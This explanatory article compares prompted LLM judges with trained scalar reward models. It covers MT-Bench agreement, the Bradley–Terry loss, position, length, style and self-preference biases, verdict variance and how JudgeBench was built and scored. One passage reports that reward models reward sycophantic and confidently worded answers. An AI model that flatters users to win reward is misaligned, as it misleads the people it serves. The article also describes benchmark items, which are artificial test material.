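# LLM-as-a-judge and trained reward models: accuracy, explanations and cost

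## Grading one model's answers with another model

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. They use the grades to rank competing chatbots, to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward when training a model further. The grader is usually either a *prompted judge* or a *scalar reward model*. A prompted judge is a general large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4 or one of its successors, that has not been trained to grade but receives grading instructions in its prompt. It typically reads two answers and writes down which is better and why. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge. A scalar reward model is a language model that has a small added output layer and is trained on preference data (records of which of two answers someone chose). It returns one number for each answer and no text.

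A prompted judge is easier to set up than a scalar reward model, and it produces written reasons for its grades. Scalar reward models are considered more accurate, mainly based on benchmarks from 2024 and early 2025.

### Why open-ended answers need a grader

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but most of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent to its models. About 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is a request for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and nobody can list all the good stories that fit.

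Researchers used to grade answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared short word sequences, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Both assume that good answers resemble one another. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. The chatbot's reply is perfectly good, but its BLEU score is 0. Liu and colleagues also compared word-overlap scores with human ratings. The best BLEU variant reached a rank correlation of only 0.36 on Twitter conversations, and no word-overlap measure had a statistically significant correlation on technical support chats. Two groups of human raters correlated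 with each other at about 0.95.

Word overlap also becomes less useful as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement was about 50%, no better than chance.

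People can do the grading, but it is expensive. The training set for that summarisation project took thousands of labeller hours. Grading in specialised fields requires experts, and RAND, the American policy research organisation, describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale. It also warns that existing LLM judges are biased and can diverge from expert opinion, especially in scientific and safety-critical subjects.

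### A number or a written verdict

The scalar reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, labellers first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards. The reward model replaces the labellers in this last step because the algorithm needs far more grades than people could supply.

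A trained reward model is an ordinary language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Skywork, which develops openly available reward models, publishes sample code that loads its 27-billion-parameter model as a text classifier with one output. This is why trained reward models are also commonly called classifier reward models.

The two graders respond differently to an example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that established the prompted judge. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A repeats three times that the money supply will increase. Assistant B describes effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

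A scalar reward model would read the conversation once with each answer and return a separate score each time, say −1.4 for A's and 2.1 for B's. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts it into the probability that a labeller would prefer B. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, read both answers together and wrote an explanation, called a *rationale*, in three short paragraphs. It described A's answer as repetitive and lacking clear examples, described B's as relevant and accurate, and preferred B.

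The instructions behind such verdicts are brief. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to explain its assessment before ending with a code for A, B or a tie. Anyone can change these criteria in a minute by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing what a scalar reward model rewards generally means collecting new preference data and training again.

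### The MT-Bench study

Several groups were already using GPT-4 as a grader in the spring of 2023. Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic comparison with human judgement that June. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. GPT-4 judged all the pairs of answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students. Each person judged at least 20 questions, was paid $20 for every 20, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. A second dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

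Agreement, in this study, is the chance that two randomly drawn judges give the same verdict on a randomly drawn question. The figures for the first turn of MT-Bench were:

| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| One person and the human majority | 90% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The abstract reports the result as over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans", and most later work repeats it in that form. The 85% excludes every vote for a tie and every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, a symptom of position bias. These exclusions remove over a third of the votes. The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the people, as Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three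 possible pairs of voters agrees, yet a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. The majority verdict is a better comparison, since no judge can agree with individual voters more often than the majority does. GPT-4's agreement with individual voters was 5 points below the majority's without ties and 15 points below it with them.

GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on the difficulty of the pairs, rising from about 70% when the two models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were badly mismatched. A set that includes LLaMA-13B has many mismatched pairs.

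Zheng and colleagues claimed two benefits for LLM judges, "scalability and explainability". LLM judges need less human involvement than voting does, which makes testing faster, and they supply explanations along with their scores, "making their outputs interpretable". The study did not claim that they were more accurate than a trained classifier, but it did include a small test of one. Vicuna-13B, an open model, was nearly useless as a judge with the standard prompt, giving the same verdict only 15% of the time when the two answers were swapped. Zheng and colleagues then trained it on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes to choose between three labels (A, B or tie) without generating any text. The trained version matched human votes 85.5% of the time with ties left out, against 87% for the far larger GPT-4. With ties counted, the gap widened to 56.8% against 66%. The result was an early sign that a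 modest amount of preference data could make a model a much better judge, although this classifier read both answers at once and so was not a scalar reward model.

These results are old, since the GPT-4 they used dates from March 2023. Agreement has not risen uniformly with newer models, because it depends heavily on the task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 began with a kappa of 0.40 because it approved too much. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised it to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. The kappa between experts was 0.724.

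When a question is subjective enough, an LLM judge can agree with the majority more often than the average person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time. An LLM judge agreed with the majority in 72% of cases, while on average 65% of voters were in the majority.

### What people prefer and what is correct

Work on reward models mostly reports *pairwise accuracy*, a simpler measure than agreement. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking one as better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs on which an evaluator picks the answer labelled better. A scalar reward model picks an answer by giving it the higher score, and a prompted judge picks one by naming it. Pairwise accuracy can be used to compare both kinds of evaluator, but what high accuracy means depends on where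 the labels came from.

When the labels record people's preferences, an evaluator can't reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose that in every pair a share *p* of labellers prefers the more popular answer. Two labellers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.726 when *p* is about 0.84. An evaluator that always picked the more popular answer would therefore match a single labeller's choices 84% of the time, or less if labellers were more divided on some pairs than on others. The study's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%, so they were about as accurate as one labeller predicting another's choices.

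Labels can instead record which answer is correct, as established by an answer key or by running the code. Correctness is not a matter of taste, so a perfect score is possible in principle. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who built the test *JudgeBench* from such labels, argue that an answer should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then have an appealing style. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question, and "Madrid" is better than both. Tan and colleagues point out that people apply this order unreliably once questions get hard. Under time pressure they tend to choose the longer or more plausible answer, and an evaluator trained on their choices may learn to do the same.

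Prompted judges can fail here too, even when they explain their reasoning. In one MT-Bench example, the task is to find the total cost of some books, which is $280. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B $295. GPT-4 listed the three subtotals correctly, as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared B correct. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the question alone, it answered $280. Preferring B is defensible because B is closer, but calling B correct is wrong, and the working GPT-4 gave looks quite convincing at a glance.

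According to *RewardBench 2*, some benchmarks for reward models test capabilities in particular skill areas, and others test agreement with human preferences.

### The claim that judges trail reward models

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition 2026), Lambert writes that many researchers have turned to generative judges, but that these "tend to be behind existing reward models" in accuracy on evaluations designed for reward models. Lambert concludes that training reward models remains an important technique for RLHF.

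The sentence appears under a heading that treats "generative reward modeling" and LLM-as-a-judge as one thing, and it explicitly includes models trained to judge. Such a *generative reward model* writes its verdict as text, like a prompted judge, but has learned from examples of judging, like a scalar reward model. If a scalar reward model beats a prompted GPT-4, the cause could be the numerical output or the training, and only a comparison with a trained judge that writes text can separate the two. The works Lambert cites for generative judging date from 2024 and 2025, and models have changed a good deal since.

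Whether the claim holds therefore depends partly on how the evaluator was trained and partly on what it is judging. Training on preference data should help most on tests of preference, because the data directly shows what labellers like. An evaluator may have to work through a problem to tell a correct proof from a subtly flawed one, and a general model that is strong at mathematics could do that better than a classifier trained on people's choices between chatbot answers.

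How well a model judges also depends on whether it reasons before it answers. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length first, were only beginning to appear in late 2024. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared "thinking" and "non-thinking" judges on tasks from the reward-model benchmark RewardBench and found that the thinking judges did better. The judges were small open models from the Qwen 3 family, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so the result does not show how much reasoning helps a judge that is already strong.

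## How a scalar reward model and a prompted judge each reach a result

Zheng and colleagues asked two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, about business etiquette in Japan. Both answers list advice on bowing, business cards, punctuality and gifts. GPT-3.5 also covers dress and learning a few Japanese phrases, while Vicuna covers formal meetings and indirect speech. Neither answer is clearly better, so the pair is a good example for showing how each kind of evaluator works.

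### From an answer to a score

A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time. A program joins the question to GPT-3.5's answer, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the language model. For each token, the model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the context of everything before it. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole question and answer, so the usual design uses only that one. The added output layer is a *linear layer*, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products to get the score. The program then does the same with the question and Vicuna's answer.

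Suppose the scores are 1.2 for GPT-3.5's answer and 0.4 for Vicuna's. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into a probability. It gives every item a positive strength, and assumes that an item beats a rival with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Reward models use the exponential of the score as the strength, so the scores themselves can be negative. For two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂:

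*P*(*y*₁ preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Here the strengths are exp(1.2) ≈ 3.32 and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, and 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) ≈ 0.69. The reward model predicts that a labeller would choose GPT-3.5's answer 69% of the time.

Training relies on the same formula. Each preference pair has a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

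loss = −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

If the labeller chose GPT-3.5's answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller chose Vicuna's, the difference is −0.8, the sigmoid is 0.31 and the loss is about 1.17. In both cases, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the preference data only once to avoid overfitting.

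Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gives 11.2 and 10.4, and the difference is still 0.8. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. The constant could also vary between prompts without affecting the loss, because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt. So if an answer about Japan scores higher than an answer about tax law, that is weak evidence that it is better.

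A scalar reward model gives a score without reasons, so a low score could reflect a factual mistake, a dull style or the labellers' taste for longer lists. The model would score an added instruction such as "reward brevity" as more text instead of applying it, because its training data contained conversations and choices but no grading instructions.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A prompted judge receives one long text. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt begins with the grading instructions, which end by telling the judge to give its verdict as A, B or, for a tie, C. The user's question and the two answers follow, with markers showing where each answer starts and ends.

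The judge writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the reply so far. The explanation comes before the verdict, so it can influence the verdict. Even so, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–30% of correct verdicts followed bad explanations.

A program then searches the reply for the bracketed letter, which is sometimes missing. In a pilot test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lost about 24% of the verdicts from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its replies reached the length limit before giving a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to a repetition fault triggered by a very small reasoning allowance. Requiring separate fields for the explanation and the verdict almost eliminated the problem.

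GPT-4 judged the two answers about Japan twice, once in each order, and chose whichever came first. When that was GPT-3.5's answer, GPT-4 described it as more detailed and organised and pointed to its advice on dress and language. After the swap, it described Vicuna's answer as more detailed and pointed to its advice on forms of address and eye contact. Both explanations mention real differences between the answers, and either would look convincing on its own. A scalar reward model would give the same two scores in either order because it scores each answer separately.

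### Comparisons, ratings and reference answers

Zheng and colleagues proposed two formats besides this pairwise comparison. In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees one answer and writes a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. In *reference-guided grading*, the prompt also contains a reference answer, and the judge must compare each answer with it and identify mistakes.

Pairwise comparison takes more work as the number of models grows, because *n* models form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six models form 15 pairs and ten form 45, and checking both orders doubles the work. Some leaderboards avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, uses an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline.

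Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences between answers, and some judges give higher ratings than others. When Ayyagari had four judges rate the same ten models' answers to MT-Bench questions, the average rating ranged from 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a rating of 8.5 would be above average from Claude but below average from Gemini.

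A reference answer, which most open-ended requests lack, helps a judge most with questions that have a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 judgments. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt contained a reference answer.

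### Ties and label probabilities

A scalar reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score. Prompted judges often do, especially on coarse scales. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats, and checked how often the top choice was also the top choice of GPT-4, whose scores came with the dataset. The results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were:

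| Format | Chance that two random answers get the same score | Prompts with a tie for first place | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50.1% | 78% | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 24.0% | 60% | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 14.3% | 45% | 60.7% |

Picking an answer at random would match GPT-4's choice 35.7% of the time. When several answers tie for first place, the developer has to pick among them at random, and accept-or-reject verdicts produced such ties for more than three quarters of the prompts. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five, which made it about as fine as a scale with 7 to 12 evenly used levels. The five-point scale was equivalent to one with three or four.

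Ties may matter less when a developer is selecting a large training set. Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the answers that each format selected and found no reliable difference between the formats, although their test could have missed a small difference.

Most of these ties arise because the program keeps only the label that the judge writes. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, and a developer can use those probabilities to calculate an average rating. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 20% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. For another answer, the chances are 10%, 50% and 40%. The judge would write "4" both times, but the average ratings are 4.1 and 4.3, which breaks the tie.

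The same method works for comparisons, and there it can also reduce position bias. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the probabilities from the two orders:

*p*′₁₂ = ½ (*p*₁₂ + (1 − *p*₂₁))

Here *p*₁₂ is the probability that the judge prefers answer 1 when answer 1 comes first, and *p*₂₁ is the probability that it prefers answer 2 when answer 2 comes first. If the judge gives the first answer 80% when that is answer 1 and 70% when it is answer 2, the two verdicts contradict each other, and the estimate for answer 1 is ½ (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.55, a slight preference.

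A developer can skip the explanation and read the label probabilities right after the prompt. A model used this way is a *decision-only judge*. It gives no reasons, like a scalar reward model, but it still follows written criteria, which a scalar reward model does not. Many commercial providers do not expose token probabilities, so the method is mainly limited to models that developers can run themselves and the few services that expose these probabilities.

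A judge that gives probabilities can still be inconsistent. Qian and colleagues found that judges sometimes prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1. Scalar scores cannot form such a loop because numbers always have an order. Qian and colleagues also combined several judges, and got better rankings when they estimated each judge's reliability from the comparisons than when they averaged the judges equally.

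### Position bias

GPT-4's reversal on the question about Japan is an example of position bias, which was severe in the judges of 2023. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each MT-Bench question and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the first answer. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text caused the bias, but did not test either idea.

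Many newer judges are much less biased by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, the newest from March 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. Each judge compared MT-Bench answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small open model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

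This measure misses reversals that cancel out, as when a judge favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others. Norman and colleagues counted individual reversals for 16 of the judges. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench.

Position bias also depends on the task and can even reverse direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 329 pairs on which the order affected its verdict. In those pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the counts were 794 and 1, although Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 4.1 points for that model on MT-Bench. Developers therefore have to measure position bias on their own task, because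 the bias on another benchmark may differ in size or even direction.

Subjective comparisons seem especially vulnerable to order effects. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contained advertising, and swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) found that order effects were secondary in side-by-side reviews of coding agents, and swapping the agents reversed none of the overall results.

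Gondara and colleagues separated position bias from real preference. Their judges gave verdicts from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the answer in the first slot. If *q* is the judge's average preference for a candidate answer and *b* is its bias towards the first slot, the average verdict is *q* + *b* when the candidate comes first and −*q* + *b* when it comes second. Half the sum of these two averages is *b*. The bias was about −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia. Nemotron gave a tie in only 42.3% of comparisons between an answer and an identical copy.

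Such a bias can decide which answers a developer keeps. Gondara and colleagues also ran tournaments in which the first answer on the list always went in the first slot. Nemotron picked that answer as the winner of 67.5% of the four-answer tournaments, compared with the 25% expected by chance, even though the list order was almost unrelated to quality.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the cost, and a judge's benchmark score depends partly on whether the benchmark applies this rule. Assigning the order at random is cheaper and works for averages over many pairs, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

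### Length and style

Scalar reward models avoid position bias by design, but they have other biases. The best-studied is a preference for long answers, which comes from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects the published evidence, reports that labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers. This is partly legitimate, because a longer answer is often more complete. But the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the labellers' choices, so a model can reduce its loss by rewarding length itself.

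In *PIKA* (2025), the correlation between length and reward was 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The longest answer got the highest reward on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, some of them for reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. These correlations don't measure how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake, since the longer answers may also have been better.

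*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to remove a reward model's preference for longer answers. One balanced the lengths of the training answers, and the other gave length a separate output in the model. Both reduced the correlation between length and reward, but overall accuracy also fell. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Reward models also respond to other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the effect of paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a preference for confident language, justified or not, and for *sycophancy*, meaning answers that agree with the user or defer to their opinion. Human labellers also reward sycophantic answers, so this bias probably comes from them. These features tend to occur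 together, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a reward model for one can cause training to favour the others more.

Prompted judges vary in how often they prefer padded answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each one by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%.

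Recent results on length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that length bias had fallen substantially. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers padded with filler, where a score of zero means no preference for length. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. Both studies included all five of these models, so the tests must account for most of the difference. Padding is the more direct test because the extra words add nothing, whereas ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length. Some prompted judges therefore still show length bias, although others no longer do. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges preferred it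 at least 88% of the time.

In a set of rankings in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 implied comparisons. That is a mild preference for longer answers, and the study didn't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

### Preference for a model's own answers

Researchers have suspected since 2023 that judges favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and for Claude-v1 the gap was 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and they considered the data too limited for a conclusion. *UDA* (2025) reports that self-preference on Arena-Hard also varies by model, from −38% to +90% relative to other judges, so some models underrate their own answers.

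A strong model may score its own answers higher because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) address this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from an independent source. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also point out that a judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so it may judge answers to that question badly, whoever wrote them.

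The control isolates the effect of authorship on the judge's vote by comparing two probabilities, using questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. The first is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. The second is the probability that it votes for an equally inferior answer from another model when that answer replaces its own. Only the difference between the two counts as self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the apparent self-preference was 39.1%, and 6.8 percentage points remained after the control.

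Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. When they controlled for this uncertainty, about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some real bias remained, and it may be larger in more capable judges. On AlpacaEval, the control removed 87% of the effect for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 but only 47% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Most of the judges in these experiments were models from 2024 or earlier.

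Tests with newer models show modest effects from self-preference. *AgentLens* had each of two frontier models review agents built on the other, and changing the judge moved the scores by about 4% of the full range. Half of the self-favouring verdicts concerned how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective of the measures. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed itself above the open model Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges placed Gemini below Qwen. Self-preference would explain that, but so might differences in how the judges treated answers cut short by the length limit.

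A scalar reward model writes no answers, so it has none of its own to favour.

### Language bias

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The judges had to pick the correct one of two answers. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and one of the Qwen models did little better than chance. The gaps were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business, which depend more on culture.

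The second experiment paired an English answer with one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, results varied by judge. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B, a multilingual model trained for judging, almost always favoured the answer in the other language.

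Judges might simply prefer familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can predict the text well. Zhou and colleagues found only a slight relationship between perplexity and preference, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4, and the language of an answer still affected preference among answers of equal perplexity. All seven judges in the study give their verdicts as text, so the results do not show whether scalar reward models have the same bias.

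### Verdicts that change between identical runs

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Verdicts on the same prompt often vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token and should give the same verdict every time. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same answers, with fixed model versions and temperature 0. The chance that two runs disagreed on a pairwise verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

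Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, which were probably the close calls, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Ayyagari lists likely causes but did not confirm any of them. Cloud services process users' requests in batches, which can change the order in which a processor adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Some models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and other users' requests can influence which ones. The hardware may also differ between requests. A tiny numerical difference can change one word of an explanation, and every later word depends on that one. Since a scalar reward model writes no text, rounding differences should matter only when two scores are almost equal.

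The changes mostly average out when models are compared overall. No model in Ayyagari's study went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and the top three were the same in every run with Gemini as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, however, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs. The limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty about neighbouring ranks than the judge's inconsistency did.

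A judge can give the same result every time and still judge poorly. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues examined, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992, but also the largest position bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97.

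## JudgeBench: telling correct answers from subtly wrong ones

JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tests whether an evaluator can tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks just as good. It consists of 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that contains a mistake, often a subtle one. In the original results, small scalar reward models scored higher than GPT-4o as a prompted judge, although neither did well. Part of that gap comes from the way the benchmark counts inconsistent verdicts.

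### Building the pairs

One JudgeBench question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, given a limit on its output power. The standard formula is ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *S* is the signal power and *N* the noise power. The output contains both signal and noise. The correct answer subtracts the noise power from the output power, which leaves *S* equal to *N* and gives 0.5 bits. The other answer treats all the output power as signal, which makes *S* twice *N* and gives 0.79 bits. Both answers are fluent, and a reader who overlooks the word "output" would probably accept either.

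Every pair started as a question with a known solution. Tan and colleagues took the questions from existing tests:

| Category | Pairs | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro: college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options |
| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar problems |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench: problems from mathematics competitions |
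| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench: problems from programming contests |

GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program compared every answer with the known solution. If the answers were all right or all wrong, Tan and colleagues dropped the question. Otherwise they paired a right answer with a wrong one. This removed most of the questions. GPT-4o gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only 347 of the 1,400 from MMLU-Pro. Tan and colleagues expected that a model that solves a problem only some of the time would also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

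An automatic checker can reject a right answer because of a formatting slip. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was instructed to write the letter of its answer five times in a row. In one case, it picked the right jaw muscle, option I, but wrote "IIIIi". If that answer had been labeled wrong and paired with a correct one, a judge could have picked the winner by noticing the slip. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check the answers as well, ignoring format, and discarded those on which the two checks disagreed.

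GPT-4o writes both answers in each pair, so style is little help in telling which is correct, and a judge's preference for its own writing favours neither. Taking the correct answer from one model and the wrong answer from another would have been simpler, but might have made the pairs too easy. A weak model's mistakes may be obvious, and an evaluator could do well by favouring the stronger model's style without checking the answers. A judge might also recognise and prefer its own writing.

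Using one model also removed length as a clue, since the correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. An evaluator that scores longer answers higher, as many scalar reward models do, gains no advantage from this on average.

### Scores from 2024 and early 2025

Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the prompted judges twice, swapping the answers the second time. A judge got credit for a pair if both verdicts favoured the correct answer, or if one did and the other was a tie. Contradictory verdicts counted as a mistake, and so did two ties. A scalar reward model's choice was the answer it scored higher.

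| Evaluator | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Skywork scalar model, 27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| InternLM2 scalar model, 20B | 62.3% | 69.4% | 66.1% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
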